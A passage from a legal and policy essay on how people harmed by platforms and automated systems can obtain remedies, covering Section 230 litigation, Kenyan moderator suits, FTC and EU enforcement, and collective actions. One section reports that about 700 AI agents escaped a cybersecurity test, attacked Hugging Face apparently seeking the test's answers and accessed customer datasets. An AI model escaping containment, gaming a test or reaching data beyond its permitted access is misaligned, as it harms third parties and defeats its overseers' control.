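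In April 2026 the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal for a different reason, Section 230. It said its earlier cases had established that "matching users with content is publishing conduct." It also found no sign that the software treated posts against the Rohingya differently from other posts. The court rejected the refugees' argument that the case was about a badly designed product, because the harm still came from what other people had written.

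The refugees' best argument may have been about the English-only reporting tool, because the same court had held in 2025 that Section 230 doesn't necessarily bar a claim over a defective reporting system. But their lawyers mentioned the language problem only once in their opening brief and not at all in their reply, so the judges treated the argument as abandoned.

The refugees also asked the court to apply the law of Myanmar, which has no equivalent of Section 230. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Doe v. Meta and the Future of the Communications Decency Act* had predicted that their efforts to avoid Section 230 immunity would probably fail. The judges accepted that Myanmar had a real interest in protecting its people, but found too little evidence of that interest in the country's law. The refugees' own expert couldn't find any Myanmar case about a social media company. This test is hard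 for people who fled persecution by their own government to meet, since they could hardly have gone to its courts to develop the law.

All three judges thought the Ninth Circuit's earlier cases had read Section 230's immunity too broadly. Judge Marsha Berzon, joined by Judge William Fletcher, would let people sue over recommendations. Judge Ryan Nelson thought the product claims would probably fail even without that immunity, because Facebook isn't a "product" under California law.

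Goldman objects that the immunity question may not affect the outcome. The appeal judges never said whether the refugees had sued too late, so the lower court's ruling that they had would remain even if the immunity disappeared. The refugees have asked a larger group of the court's judges to rehear the case, and the dismissal stands unless the court agrees. Meta opposed the request in June 2026 (Law360's *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*).

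### A murder in Ethiopia and a court in Kenya

In October 2021, during Ethiopia's civil war, Facebook posts accused Meareg Amare, a chemistry professor in Bahir Dar, of supporting Tigrayan rebels. His son, Abrham Meareg, says the accusation was false. The posts gave the professor's home address and university department (Goldberg, 2026, *Facebook Posts ‘Led To My Dad’s Murder’*).

Other users called him a snake. Some complained that the posts would only warn him, and urged people to act quickly (Gathimba, 2026, *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*). On November 3, three weeks after the first post, a group of men followed him home and shot him dead.

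Abrham had asked Facebook to remove the posts and says it ignored him. According to Global Witness' *Africa*, Facebook's moderators had removed neither post before the murder.

The connection between post and violence is much more direct here than in the Rohingya case, because the posts gave one man's name and where to find him. Abrham would still need evidence that the killers saw the posts, and that Facebook's software showed the posts to people who wouldn't otherwise have seen them. Only Meta is likely to have records of who saw them.

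He sued in Kenya's High Court in December 2022 with Fisseha Tekle, an Amnesty International researcher who says he also faced threats on Facebook, and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan legal organization. According to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025), their petition cites its reporting with the Observer newspaper on other Ethiopian families who blamed Facebook posts for killings. Global Witness, a campaign group that has formally joined the case, had tested Facebook's screening by submitting 12 advertisements containing hate speech in Amharic, one of Ethiopia's main languages. Facebook approved all 12. The test shows a serious weakness in how Facebook screened advertisements, but ordinary posts may go through different checks.

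The petitioners want Meta to create two funds for victims, totaling about £1.8 billion. They also want an apology, more moderators who know the relevant languages, and changes to stop the software from promoting incitement. Foxglove, a British nonprofit that supports the case, says in *The case Meta has fought tooth and nail to stop* that Meta could have ended it years ago by apologizing and making its platform safer.

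Meta argued that Kenya's constitution doesn't cover harm to Ethiopians in Ethiopia and that it had no employees in Kenya. It also said Facebook's terms of service require disputes to be heard in a court in the United States. If that argument had succeeded, Section 230 would probably have been an obstacle for the petitioners, as it was for the Rohingya refugees.

In April 2025 the High Court refused to dismiss the petition. It held that it had jurisdiction over alleged rights violations connected to moderation work in Nairobi, and that only a trial could settle how strong the connection was. Global Freedom of Expression's *Tekle Fisseha Mengistu and Katiba Institute and 1 Others vs Global Witness* (2025) explains that the judge also asked for a panel of at least three judges because the case raised unsettled questions, including whether Kenya's constitution applies to a decision made in Kenya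 that injures someone abroad.

Meta appealed. In mid-2026, more than 1,300 days after the case began, Foxglove was still waiting to learn whether it could go ahead. The case was due back in the High Court on November 12. No court had yet decided whether Facebook contributed to the professor's death. Even if the petitioners win, they may have trouble collecting from a company that says it has nothing in Kenya. They might have to ask an American court to enforce the judgment, and Meta could raise its free-speech arguments again.

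### The people who review the posts

Meta paid an outsourcing company, Sama, to have moderators in Nairobi review posts for much of Africa. Some of the moderators told the Associated Press that they earned about $414 a month watching horrific material for eight hours a day, with little proper counseling (ABC News' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court*). A Nairobi psychiatrist later diagnosed more than 140 of the moderators with post-traumatic stress disorder.

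Daniel Motaung, a South African moderator, sued in 2022. In March 2023 more than 180 others sued after Sama ended their jobs. According to the legal blog Conflict of Laws, they alleged that Meta had told its next contractor not to hire them. Between them, the two cases include claims of human trafficking, unfair dismissal and breaking up a union. Meta and Sama have defended how they treated the workers. Meta also argued that it wasn't based in Kenya and didn't employ them.

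In June 2023 Judge Byram Ongaya called Meta the "true employer" of the moderators, according to Foxglove's *Huge ruling in Kenyan court threatens global model of outsourced content moderation* (2023). One of his reasons was that they worked with Facebook's own software. He ordered psychological care for them and told Meta and Sama to pay the costs of the application, according to Mc Laughlin's *Kenyan employment court rules that Meta must provide psychological care* (2023).

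The moderators have found it harder to get money. The two sides tried mediation, but in October 2023 the moderators rejected an offer as too low. That December another judge found that Meta had not deliberately disobeyed the court by leaving the moderators unpaid (DW's *Kenya*, 2023). In September 2024 an appeals court confirmed that they could sue Meta in Kenya. The employment court postponed rulings due in February 2026 (allAfrica's *Kenya*, 2026), then ruled for 187 moderators that April (Ground News' *Kenya*, 2026).

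The moderators have got further than Abrham, probably because their case is easier to prove. They can show what they watched and who controlled their work, and they don't have to prove how a ranking algorithm changed strangers' behavior. They also know each other, which helps them organize. But many are migrants, and a worker who loses her job may have to leave the country where her case is.

American moderators did better in 2020, when Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a class action by more than 10,000 of them, with at least $1,000 for each.

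### Claims about design and AI-written text

Some American courts now let people sue over a platform's own conduct. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents sued over a Snapchat feature that showed a user's speed, after their sons died in a car going more than 100 mph. The Ninth Circuit allowed the claim because it didn't depend on anything another user had posted.

In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), an appeals court in Philadelphia held that Section 230 didn't protect TikTok from a claim over videos it had recommended. TikTok had shown a ten-year-old girl "Blackout Challenge" videos, which encourage people to choke themselves, and she died attempting the challenge. The Supreme Court had recently described a platform's choices about what to display as its own expression. The appeals court reasoned that TikTok's recommendations were therefore its own speech, not information provided by somebody else,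 so Section 230 didn't apply. As a result, a family in Pennsylvania can bring a claim that would fail in California.

About 2,400 lawsuits allege that social media is addictive. The trial judge let some of the design claims proceed and barred others, according to EPIC, a privacy organization. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit let the suits continue without deciding whether her ruling was correct (Stanciuc, 2026, *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered*).

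The immunity probably covers even less of what a chatbot writes. If a chatbot invents a crime and attributes it to a real person, no other user wrote the accusation. Justice Neil Gorsuch made a similar point at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023. Character.AI was sued by the mother of a 14-year-old who had talked to its chatbot for months and then killed himself. In its first attempt to end the case, the company argued that the chatbot's words were protected speech and didn't rely on Section 230. In May 2025 a Florida judge declined to accept that argument at such an early stage, and the company agreed to settle in January 2026. It is harder to tell whether the immunity covers AI summaries of other people's posts, because a falsehood may come from a post, the software, or the way the software combined several posts.

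### Remedies that leave room for free speech

The case for giving platforms immunity is strongest when someone seeks damages for what users write, because platforms that fear paying damages delete too much. It is much weaker when the remedy costs little and concerns one post.

Dawn Hassell, a San Francisco lawyer, sued a former client over reviews on Yelp. The client never responded, and a judge found the reviews defamatory and ordered Yelp to remove them. Although Hassell wanted no money from Yelp, the California Supreme Court held in 2018 that Section 230 protected Yelp from the order. Caution was reasonable because nobody had argued the reviewer's side, and a dishonest business could use an uncontested lawsuit to erase true complaints. But a court could reduce that risk by letting Yelp challenge the order before it had to comply.

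American copyright law already works somewhat like this. Platforms that host users' files generally keep their protection from liability only if they remove material after a proper complaint, and the user can ask for it back. People abuse the system with false complaints, which is a reason not to extend it to every kind of harm. Requiring platforms to provide a reporting tool in the languages people use would carry less risk, because the platforms would still decide what to remove.

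Delay is a bigger problem. Under the EU's rules, an independent body normally has 90 days to decide a dispute, but Meareg Amare was dead three weeks after the first post. Someone in his position needs a person at the platform to read an urgent report within hours. A platform could offer that without monitoring everyone's posts, though it would have to pay enough reviewers who understand the language.

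## Enforcement by regulators and attorneys general

In public enforcement, a regulator, an attorney general (a government's chief lawyer) or a prosecutor can act on an injury even if nobody has made a claim. They may seek to punish a breach of the law, stop it or obtain repayment.

Regulators and attorneys general can sue without having been injured themselves, because a government has a legal interest in seeing its laws obeyed. They can usually demand documents and question employees before deciding whether to sue, whereas Derek Mobley had to guess how Workday's software worked and then persuade a judge that his guess was plausible. They may also be able to act before anyone is hurt. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can treat a business practice as unfair if it "causes or is likely to cause" substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid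 and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. The 6,332 people whose false terrorist alerts stayed in TransUnion's files could not claim damages for them, but under a test like the FTC's, an official could have acted before the company sent out any alerts.

Fines can also restore some of the deterrence lost when people don't sue. In the earlier example, a company could prevent 100 injuries by spending $3 million, but expects to pay only $2 million because just 20 of the injured people would sue. If the company also faces a one-in-four chance of a fine, any fine above $4 million makes the precaution cheaper. If nobody sues, a damages multiplier has no effect, but a fine above $12 million still makes the precaution cheaper. A low cap can keep fines from reaching these levels. California's 2025 law on advanced AI limits penalties to $1 million per violation, which at the same odds adds only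 $250,000 to the expected cost of each violation.

### What officials can do, and who gets the money

| Power | Example | Does money reach injured people? |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation | California's subpoena to OpenAI, 2026 | No |
| Order to stop or change | Rite Aid's ban on facial recognition, 2023 | Not usually |
| Fine | Facebook's $5 billion privacy penalty, 2019 | Not usually |
| Repayment | $11 million for renters from a TransUnion company, 2023 | Yes |
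| Deletion of a model | Everalbum's face-recognition software, 2021 | No |
| Prosecution | The payday lender Scott Tucker, convicted in 2017 | Sometimes |

The power to investigate may be the most useful one for people who don't know that software harmed them, because an official can compare how a system treated thousands of people. But investigators usually keep what they collect confidential unless they go to court, so an injured person may learn nothing from it. If an official orders a company to tell everyone affected by a faulty score, those people can bring their own claims.

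Ordering a company to delete a model takes away what it gained by breaking the law. The FTC alleged that Everalbum, a photo-storage company, had trained face-recognition software on customers' pictures without proper consent, and made it destroy both the pictures and the resulting models. Nobody had to work out how much each customer had lost. However, deletion may destroy evidence that someone later needs to prove a model misjudged her, so an official should probably arrange for a sealed copy to be kept for a few years.

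Prosecutors have to prove their case beyond reasonable doubt, and usually that somebody meant to break the law, so lies are easier to prosecute than badly designed software. Cruise's criminal fine was for a false report, not for dragging a pedestrian. A court can order a convicted person to repay victims, and prosecutors can sometimes give victims money they have seized.

### The shoppers Rite Aid's software took for thieves

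From 2012 to 2020 Rite Aid, then one of the largest American drugstore chains, used facial recognition in hundreds of its stores. The software compared shoppers' faces with a database of people the company suspected of shoplifting or other trouble. When it found a match, it alerted employees, who might follow or search the shopper, tell her to leave, or call the police.

Rite Aid's facial recognition matches were often wrong. Retail TouchPoints' *FTC Imposes 5-Year Ban on Rite Aid's 'Reckless' Use* (2023) reported that the FTC counted "thousands" of false matches. The agency's complaint describes a single database entry that set off more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores in five days. In another case, employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl. According to the FTC's *Rite Aid Banned from Using AI Facial Recognition* (2023), the software falsely tagged women and people of color in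 particular. VentureBeat's *FTC bans Rite Aid from using facial recognition surveillance for five years* notes that Rite Aid had not properly tested the software's accuracy.

The FTC also alleged that Rite Aid didn't tell shoppers about the software and discouraged employees from mentioning it. A woman ordered out of a store would have known that she had been humiliated but would probably have blamed the employee. She might have had a claim for defamation or false imprisonment, though few lawyers would take a case over such a brief incident. The law that the FTC relied on gives individuals no right to sue.

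In December 2023 Rite Aid agreed to an FTC order that barred it from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. It had to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms built from them. The order also covered other automated biometric systems. Rite Aid would have to notify people when it acted against them because of such a system and, according to Compliance Chief 360's *FTC Bans Rite Aid from Using Facial Recognition for Five Years*, answer their complaints in writing. Rite Aid disagreed with the allegations, according to Tom Murphy's *Rite Aid banned from facial recognition tech use for 5 years*.

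The shoppers received no money. Rite Aid was in bankruptcy and had little to pay them with. The company had stopped using the software more than three years before the settlement, and it closed its last stores in October 2025, less than two years into the ban. The order probably did more to warn other retailers than to protect Rite Aid's customers.

### How the Supreme Court narrowed repayment

Even if Rite Aid had been rich, the FTC would have struggled to get money for the company's shoppers because of a Supreme Court decision about a payday lender. Scott Tucker's companies misled borrowers about the cost of short-term loans, and a trial judge ordered him to pay $1.27 billion in restitution and surrendered profits, according to Justia's *AMG Capital Management, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2021). The judge relied on section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which lets the agency ask a court for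 "a permanent injunction," an order about future conduct.

In April 2021 the Supreme Court unanimously held that section 13(b) of the FTC Act doesn't allow orders to pay money. Other parts of the act do allow them under certain conditions, and the Court reasoned that those conditions would mean little if the FTC could avoid them by using section 13(b). The Congressional Research Service's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) explains that section 13(b) had been the agency's main way of getting money from first-time violators. By the FTC's count, it had used the section to return $11.2 billion to consumers in the previous five years.

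The route that remains is slower. The FTC first has to win an order in its own administrative proceedings, as Cleary Gottlieb's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) describes, and then go to court. There it has to show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. It generally has three years from the conduct to start. (If a company has broken one of the FTC's specific rules, the agency can go straight to court.)

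Rite Aid stopped using the software in July 2020 and the FTC acted in December 2023, so the deadline had probably passed. The agency would also have had trouble showing dishonesty, since its main complaint was that Rite Aid had been careless. Restitution normally returns money that people paid, and a shopper whom an employee accused in front of her children had paid nothing for the face scan.

Other laws still allow repayment. In 2023 the FTC and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a separate federal agency with wider powers to recover money, accused a TransUnion company of sending landlords inaccurate eviction records. The company agreed to pay $11 million to renters and a $4 million penalty. The case resembles that of the man who lost a flat because a program confused him with a stranger, and renters could be paid without suing. Tucker's borrowers also did better than the Supreme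 Court ruling suggests. Prosecutors had obtained $528 million from his bank, and in 2018 the government began returning $505 million to borrowers.

The House of Representatives voted in 2021 to restore the FTC's power under section 13(b), but the bill died in the Senate.

### California's suit against OpenAI

State attorneys general don't depend on the FTC Act. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over an attack by its AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, about 700 agents took part in the July attack, which lasted two and a half days. The agents had escaped from a cybersecurity test. Hugging Face said they seemed to be looking for the test's answers and had accessed five customer datasets.

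Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, didn't keep a close enough watch on its tests and gave the public a false picture of how safely it worked. The company told investigators, according to the complaint, that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 testing incidents, but it had made only 27 of them public. If that's right, the investigation revealed more than 50 incidents that people outside OpenAI could not have sued over because they didn't know about them.

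The suit relies on public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. An attorney general can sue for public nuisance without showing the special injury that a private person would need. Bonta can therefore ask a court to address the risk that such agents pose to critical infrastructure, even though most Californians have suffered no harm from them.

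In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), an OpenAI spokesperson said the suit appears to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said that since the attack OpenAI had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from instructions. His comparison with other labs is a fair point about whom Bonta chose to sue, but it doesn't rebut the charge that OpenAI misled people. No court has ruled on the allegations.

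Bonta wants court orders to change OpenAI's conduct, restitution, any profits from the alleged violations, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. The total penalty depends on what counts as a violation. If each of 80 incidents counts as one, the two defendants would owe $400,000 between them. They could owe far more if the court counts every misleading statement that reached a customer. In a suit over Johnson & Johnson's pelvic mesh implants, California courts counted misleading brochures and other marketing, and imposed $302 million in penalties.

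Little of this money would go to the people whose data the agents reached. Restitution could return part of what misled subscribers paid OpenAI, but Hugging Face's five affected customers would have to bring their own claims to recover any losses. Surrendered profits could go to a state fund for victims of consumer fraud, although an internal test has no obvious profits. Money from a public nuisance case normally pays for removing the hazard. When three paint makers agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million over lead in California homes, the money was for cleaning up the homes, not for children the paint had poisoned.

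### Europe's fines and the right to complain

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. National authorities enforce most of the act's other rules. Fines for practices the act bans, such as certain kinds of social scoring, can reach 7 percent of worldwide annual revenue.

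Anyone with reason to think that a company has broken the EU AI Act can complain to a national authority without showing that they were injured. A journalist who discovers a biased hiring tool can therefore complain even if none of the rejected applicants knows about the tool. The authority has to take the complaint into account, but the act doesn't guarantee the complainant a decision, or compensation if the complaint proves correct. For general-purpose models, the act gives a specific right to complain to the Commission only to companies that build products on them, though members of the public can still write to the Commission.

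European data protection law gives individuals more recourse. A person whose data a company misuses can complain to a regulator, take the regulator to court if it ignores the complaint for three months, and claim compensation from the company. A rejected job applicant may therefore do better to complain about how the employer handled her data than about its AI.

A regulator's work could still help some injured people get compensation. An official who found that an AI-controlled insulin pump broke mandatory safety rules would have established the hardest part of a patient's case under the revised Product Liability Directive.

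### What the SAFE AI Act would add

In early December 2026, two Democrats and a Republican in the US House of Representatives published a draft of the SAFE AI Act, which combines public enforcement with liability. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the bill would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. This would help an organization in Hugging Face's position, which might be unable to prove the intent that the main hacking statute requires.

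Other parts of the draft don't depend on anyone bringing a claim. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used or released them. The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. According to the sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), the draft also includes civil penalties, and states could adopt stronger protections. Hashim and colleagues see the timetable as the draft's biggest problem. Emergency powers would start almost immediately, but most measures wouldn't take effect for 18 months.

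The draft focuses on the most advanced models, so it would do little for someone harmed by errors in a drugstore camera system or a tenant score, since simple software can cause those injuries. Another proposal, the CLAIM Act, relies on private suits and would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

### Political choices about whom to sue

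Attorneys general in most states are elected, and many hope to become governor. In June 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, accusing them of hiding ChatGPT's dangers, including from parents of the children who used it (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). A month later he sided with Tesla against the people who had won the *Benavides* verdict, so injured Floridians can't count on his help.

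Officials can also be too lenient. The Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) describes a letter in which more than 50 labor, philanthropic and civic groups asked California Attorney General Rob Bonta to revisit a deal that let OpenAI restructure as a for-profit company. The groups thought the deal did too little to protect the company's charitable mission. Six months later, Bonta sued OpenAI over a different matter.

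A change of government can undo an enforcement order after the case has ended, and the people the order protects have no say in the decision. In 2024 the FTC barred Rytr, a small company, from selling an AI tool for writing customer reviews, saying the tool could flood the market with fake ones. In December 2025, under new leadership, the FTC set the order aside, citing President Trump's plan to remove obstacles to AI. The original case did have a weakness, since the agency had not shown that anyone posted a fake review written with the tool.

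Federal officials have made vaguer threats too. Eastland reports that in October 2026 a White House task force told AI companies to "remedy any and all harm" from incidents, without saying what would happen if they didn't. This vagueness lets the government punish companies it dislikes and spare those it favors.

Party loyalty doesn't explain every enforcement decision, though. Uthmeier, a Republican, and Bonta, a Democrat, both sued OpenAI. Pennsylvania's Republican attorney general joined a coalition demanding answers about the Hugging Face attack, according to his office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. A company would need many political allies to avoid enforcement by all 50 states and several federal agencies. Private lawyers are also selective, since they choose cases that pay. An official could take the $30,000 overdose case because it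 matters to other patients, even if it would never earn a fee.

### Too few people who understand the software

AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) argues that attorneys general and courts may lack the expertise to oversee complex AI. It warns that enforcement could then fall mostly on smaller companies, which are less able to cope with the rules.

Some evidence supports both worries. New York City's consumer agency checked 32 companies' compliance with the city's hiring-software law and found one problem. State auditors reviewing the same companies found at least 17 possible problems. The FTC had about 1,300 employees in 2024, fewer than in 1980, to cover consumer protection and competition across most of the US economy. The targets of a group of AI cases it announced that September included Rytr, DoNotPay (a "robot lawyer" service) and several sellers of get-rich-quick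 schemes, but no major AI developer.

California's suit shows that a state with a large legal staff can take on a leading lab. An agency, like a class action, can also spread the cost of an expert over thousands of people. The embedded evaluators in the SAFE AI Act would go further by learning how a model behaves before anything went wrong. The government would have to pay enough to hire them, and they would have to avoid growing too close to the companies where they worked.

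### Fines that go to the treasury

Facebook's $5 billion penalty went to the US Treasury. None of it went to the users whose privacy the company had violated, though many of them later shared in a $725 million class action settlement.

This is less of a problem for deterrence than for compensation, because a company loses the same amount whoever receives it. But governments can both deter companies and compensate victims. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau pays its penalties into a fund for victims and can use the money from one case to pay people in another. In December 2024 it announced $1.8 billion for 4.3 million people whom credit-repair companies had illegally charged. Those companies had gone bankrupt, so a lawsuit against them would probably have recovered very little.

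Pooling penalties in this way is one of the few remedies that work when a wrongdoer cannot pay a judgment. But the fund generally covers only out-of-pocket losses, which leaves out a shopper whose main injury was humiliation. It also depends on the bureau continuing to bring cases, and in 2025 the Trump administration tried to lay off most of its staff.

### When the government is the wrongdoer

Officials rarely sue their own government, and fining it makes less sense than fining a company. Australian taxpayers paid for robodebt, and a fine would have added to their bill. The EU's AI Act lets each country decide whether and to what extent its public bodies can be fined.

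Britain's data protection regulator openly reduces fines for public bodies to avoid taking money from public services. In 2023 Northern Ireland's police accidentally published details of all their officers and staff, some of whom had reason to fear attacks by paramilitaries. The regulator said it would ordinarily have fined the force £5.6 million, but it reduced the fine to £750,000. This is understandable, but it means an agency faces a smaller fine than a company would for the same mistake.

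When a government agency causes the harm, orders work better than fines, especially if they come from a watchdog that ministers can't dismiss. After Australia unlawfully cancelled job-seekers' payments, its ombudsman could only recommend changes; an enforceable power to halt the software would have been stronger. A different level of government can also step in. The US Justice Department sued Florida in 2013 over disabled children who were living in nursing homes because the state hadn't provided enough care at home. It won an order in 2023, by which time a child who was eight when the case began was an adult.

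## Organisations allowed to sue or complain for others

When an injured person can't sue and officials won't, the law sometimes lets someone else act for them. The simplest case is a guardian. In April 2016 Carmen Arroyo tried to move her disabled son, Mikhail, into her apartment complex in Connecticut. She was his conservator, legally in charge of his affairs. The complex rejected him after software from CoreLogic, a tenant-screening company, reported "disqualifying records," according to Justia. For a time CoreLogic also insisted on a power of attorney, which made it impossible for her to get his file, according to Justia's summary of the later appeal. This was an unsuitable request to make of a conservator, because people grant a power of attorney while they can still manage their own affairs.

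Mikhail's lawsuit happened because his mother noticed the refusal and pursued it. Many people who can't act for themselves have no one to do this for them. An organisation may be able to act for them, either at their request or because the law lets it sue in the public interest. In a few fields, a private person can enforce a public law and keep part of the penalty.

| Who acts | Does anyone have to identify the injured people? | Who can receive money? |
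|---|---|---|
| A guardian | Yes | The injured person |
| An organization acting for named people | Yes, and they usually have to agree | Those people |
| An organization acting in the public interest | Not always | Often nobody |
| A private person enforcing a public law | No | Mostly the government and that person |

The US False Claims Act lets a private person sue a company that has defrauded the federal government and keep up to 30 percent of the money recovered. Suppose a software firm collects $10 million in federal Medicaid money for a tool that sets hours of home care, knowing the tool miscounts them. An engineer at the firm could sue even if no patient knew why her hours had fallen. The act sets damages at three times the government's loss, so the firm might pay $30 million and the engineer might get $9 million of it. The Supreme Court held in 2000 that people who sue this way have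 standing, because the government has in effect assigned them part of its claim.

The engineer has inside knowledge that the patients lack and a strong reason to use it. But the patients would get none of the $30 million, and the act wouldn't apply to a program that a private landlord bought with his own money.

### How Dutch organizations stopped SyRI

SyRI was a Dutch government system for detecting possible benefit and tax fraud. It linked records from municipalities, the tax authority, benefits agencies and other bodies, and used a secret risk model to flag people for investigation. The government used it only in what it considered problem neighborhoods. The government didn't tell people that SyRI had flagged them, although they could ask whether a register listed them.

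Four civil-society organizations, a council representing benefit claimants and two individual writers sued over the SyRI legislation in March 2018. In *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), the Hague District Court first had to decide which of them could bring the case. It excluded the two writers because they had no facts suggesting that SyRI had processed their data, and the claimants' council because it wasn't a legal entity.

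The four organizations could continue, because Dutch law lets an organization defend interests set out in its founding documents. One of them, Privacy First, represented everyone in the Netherlands and didn't have to identify anyone SyRI had flagged. US federal courts, by contrast, require a concrete injury, so an organization with only a general concern can't sue.

The court accepted that the state could use new technology to fight fraud, but objected that nobody outside the government could check how SyRI chose people. The law allowed so many kinds of data that the judges struggled to think of any it excluded, and no independent body reviewed a project before it began. The judges saw a risk that the model would link fraud to poverty or an immigrant background, and without seeing the model they couldn't tell whether the safeguards were good enough. They held that the SyRI rules violated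 the right to private life and had no binding effect.

Nobody received compensation, partly because nobody had asked for it. Dutch organisations could not seek collective damages until a new law took effect in 2020, as Loyens & Loeff's *Almost 5 years of class actions under the WAMCA* explains. The court also refused to make the state disclose the risk models used in two projects, because it said the organisations could ask an administrative court for them. A family that investigators had wrongly visited because of SyRI therefore got no new evidence for a claim of its own.

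Even so, the judgment protected people who did not know they were at risk. If the Dutch court had required a claimant who could prove that SyRI had used her data, the case would probably have ended with the two writers' claims.

### Representative actions in the EU

Since 2023 the EU's Representative Actions Directive has required member states to let "qualified entities" sue businesses that break certain EU laws, including the data protection regulation and the AI Act. The consolidated text (European Union, 2024) defines these entities as organizations or public bodies that represent consumers' interests and that a member state has designated to bring such cases.

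A qualified entity can ask a court to stop an unlawful practice without finding a consumer who lost money or proving that the company was careless. It can also seek compensation, but then the court needs a way to work out who was harmed and by how much. Each country decides whether its own residents must sign up for compensation or are included unless they opt out.

The directive covers "traders", meaning people and organisations acting for business purposes. A publicly owned company can be a trader, but an agency checking welfare claims for fraud ordinarily isn't, so the directive would have been of little use against SyRI. It probably doesn't help rejected job applicants either, because they are not acting as consumers.

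By June 2026, 81 entities had been approved to sue across borders, according to Arthur Cox's *Representative actions in Ireland mid year 2026 update* (2026). Spain was the only member state that had not fully adopted the directive. BEUC's *From collective harm to redress* (2026), a newsletter from the European federation of consumer groups, describes cases mostly about prices, fees and online advertising. A Dutch foundation's planned case against Snapchat is closer to the injuries discussed here. The foundation alleges that the app is addictive by design and exposes children to harmful content, and it seeks up to €1,000 per user.

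These cases move slowly. Dutch courts take an average of 554 days just to decide whether a collective action can go ahead. A Slovenian court took almost four years to dismiss a consumer group's case against a bank at that same stage. Ireland's first representative action, over how Microsoft's advertising system handles personal data, was due for a trial of preliminary issues in June 2026, more than a year after the court let the Irish Council for Civil Liberties start it.

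Cases can still help people who never join them. In June 2026 an Austrian consumer group persuaded the country's supreme court that 14 Ryanair fee clauses were unlawful. The group then published a template letter that passengers could use to ask for refunds. Passengers who use it don't have to prove that the clause was unlawful, but they need to know they paid the fee.

### Complaints under data protection law

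Article 80(1) of the EU's data protection regulation also lets a person ask a nonprofit to complain to a regulator or go to court for her, and to claim compensation if national law allows. In 2025 the Austrian group noyb used this route to complain to Norway's data protection regulator for Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian whom ChatGPT had falsely described as having murdered two of his sons. The arrangement suits a case like this because Holmen knew about the falsehood and needed legal help.

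The second paragraph lets countries allow organisations to act without being asked. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that a German consumer group could sue Meta this way without identifying a person whose rights Meta had violated. But the provision doesn't mention compensation, and lawyers disagree about whether an organisation can claim it for people who haven't asked. A Rotterdam court put the question to the Court of Justice in August 2025, in a case against Amazon (Court of Justice of the EU's *Case C-523/25, Stichting Data Bescherming Nederland* (2025)). The Court of Justice does not seem to have answered yet.

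Dutch organisations have brought collective cases anyway. BEUC cites research that counted 16 such cases on data protection since 2020, with claims worth more than €80 billion in total. The organisations have had trouble showing that everyone they represent suffered damage. CMS's *Netherlands court dismisses mass damage claims in data protection case* describes a ruling that only people harmed by a data breach could recover for distress. According to CMS, cases against TikTok that began in 2021 had not reached the main issues by late 2025.

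An organization that seeks only to stop a practice can avoid most of these difficulties, because it doesn't need to establish, for example, how a cookie affected each of ten million people. But it gives up the money that injured people might have received.

### Equality bodies and AI documents

Equality bodies are public institutions that fight discrimination. Some can sue in their own name. In 2008 the Court of Justice considered a Belgian equality body's case against a door company whose director had said publicly that he would not hire immigrants as fitters. No rejected applicant had come forward. The court held that this could still be unlawful discrimination, since the director's words would probably put people off applying.

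Employers rarely disclose that they use biased software, so an equality body needs documents. The AI Act originally let equality bodies request these directly from AI companies, as the European Disability Forum's *6 ways the AI Omnibus weakens protections for persons with disabilities* notes. Under amendments agreed in 2026, they must go through a market surveillance authority, the national agency that enforces the act. The authority must give the equality body what it needs and, where necessary, get it from the company "without undue delay" (Council of the EU, 2026).

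EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by digital rights groups, argues that the extra step will slow oversight, especially of systems used by police and migration authorities. That seems likely, although an agency that can penalize a company may get a better answer than an equality body writing alone. Equality bodies keep whatever powers they have under other laws. They can also ask the authority to arrange a test of a system if the documents don't settle whether it discriminates.

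In late 2026, most of the documents that equality bodies have a right to see are ones companies don't yet have to write. The AI Act's main duties for systems used in areas such as hiring and access to essential services don't start until December 2, 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. EDRi says public authorities have until August 2030.

### Narrower standing in the United States

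American organizations can sue for their members if at least one member could have sued alone. A tenants' union can do this if it knows a screening program rejected one of its members, but not if none of the members realizes what happened.

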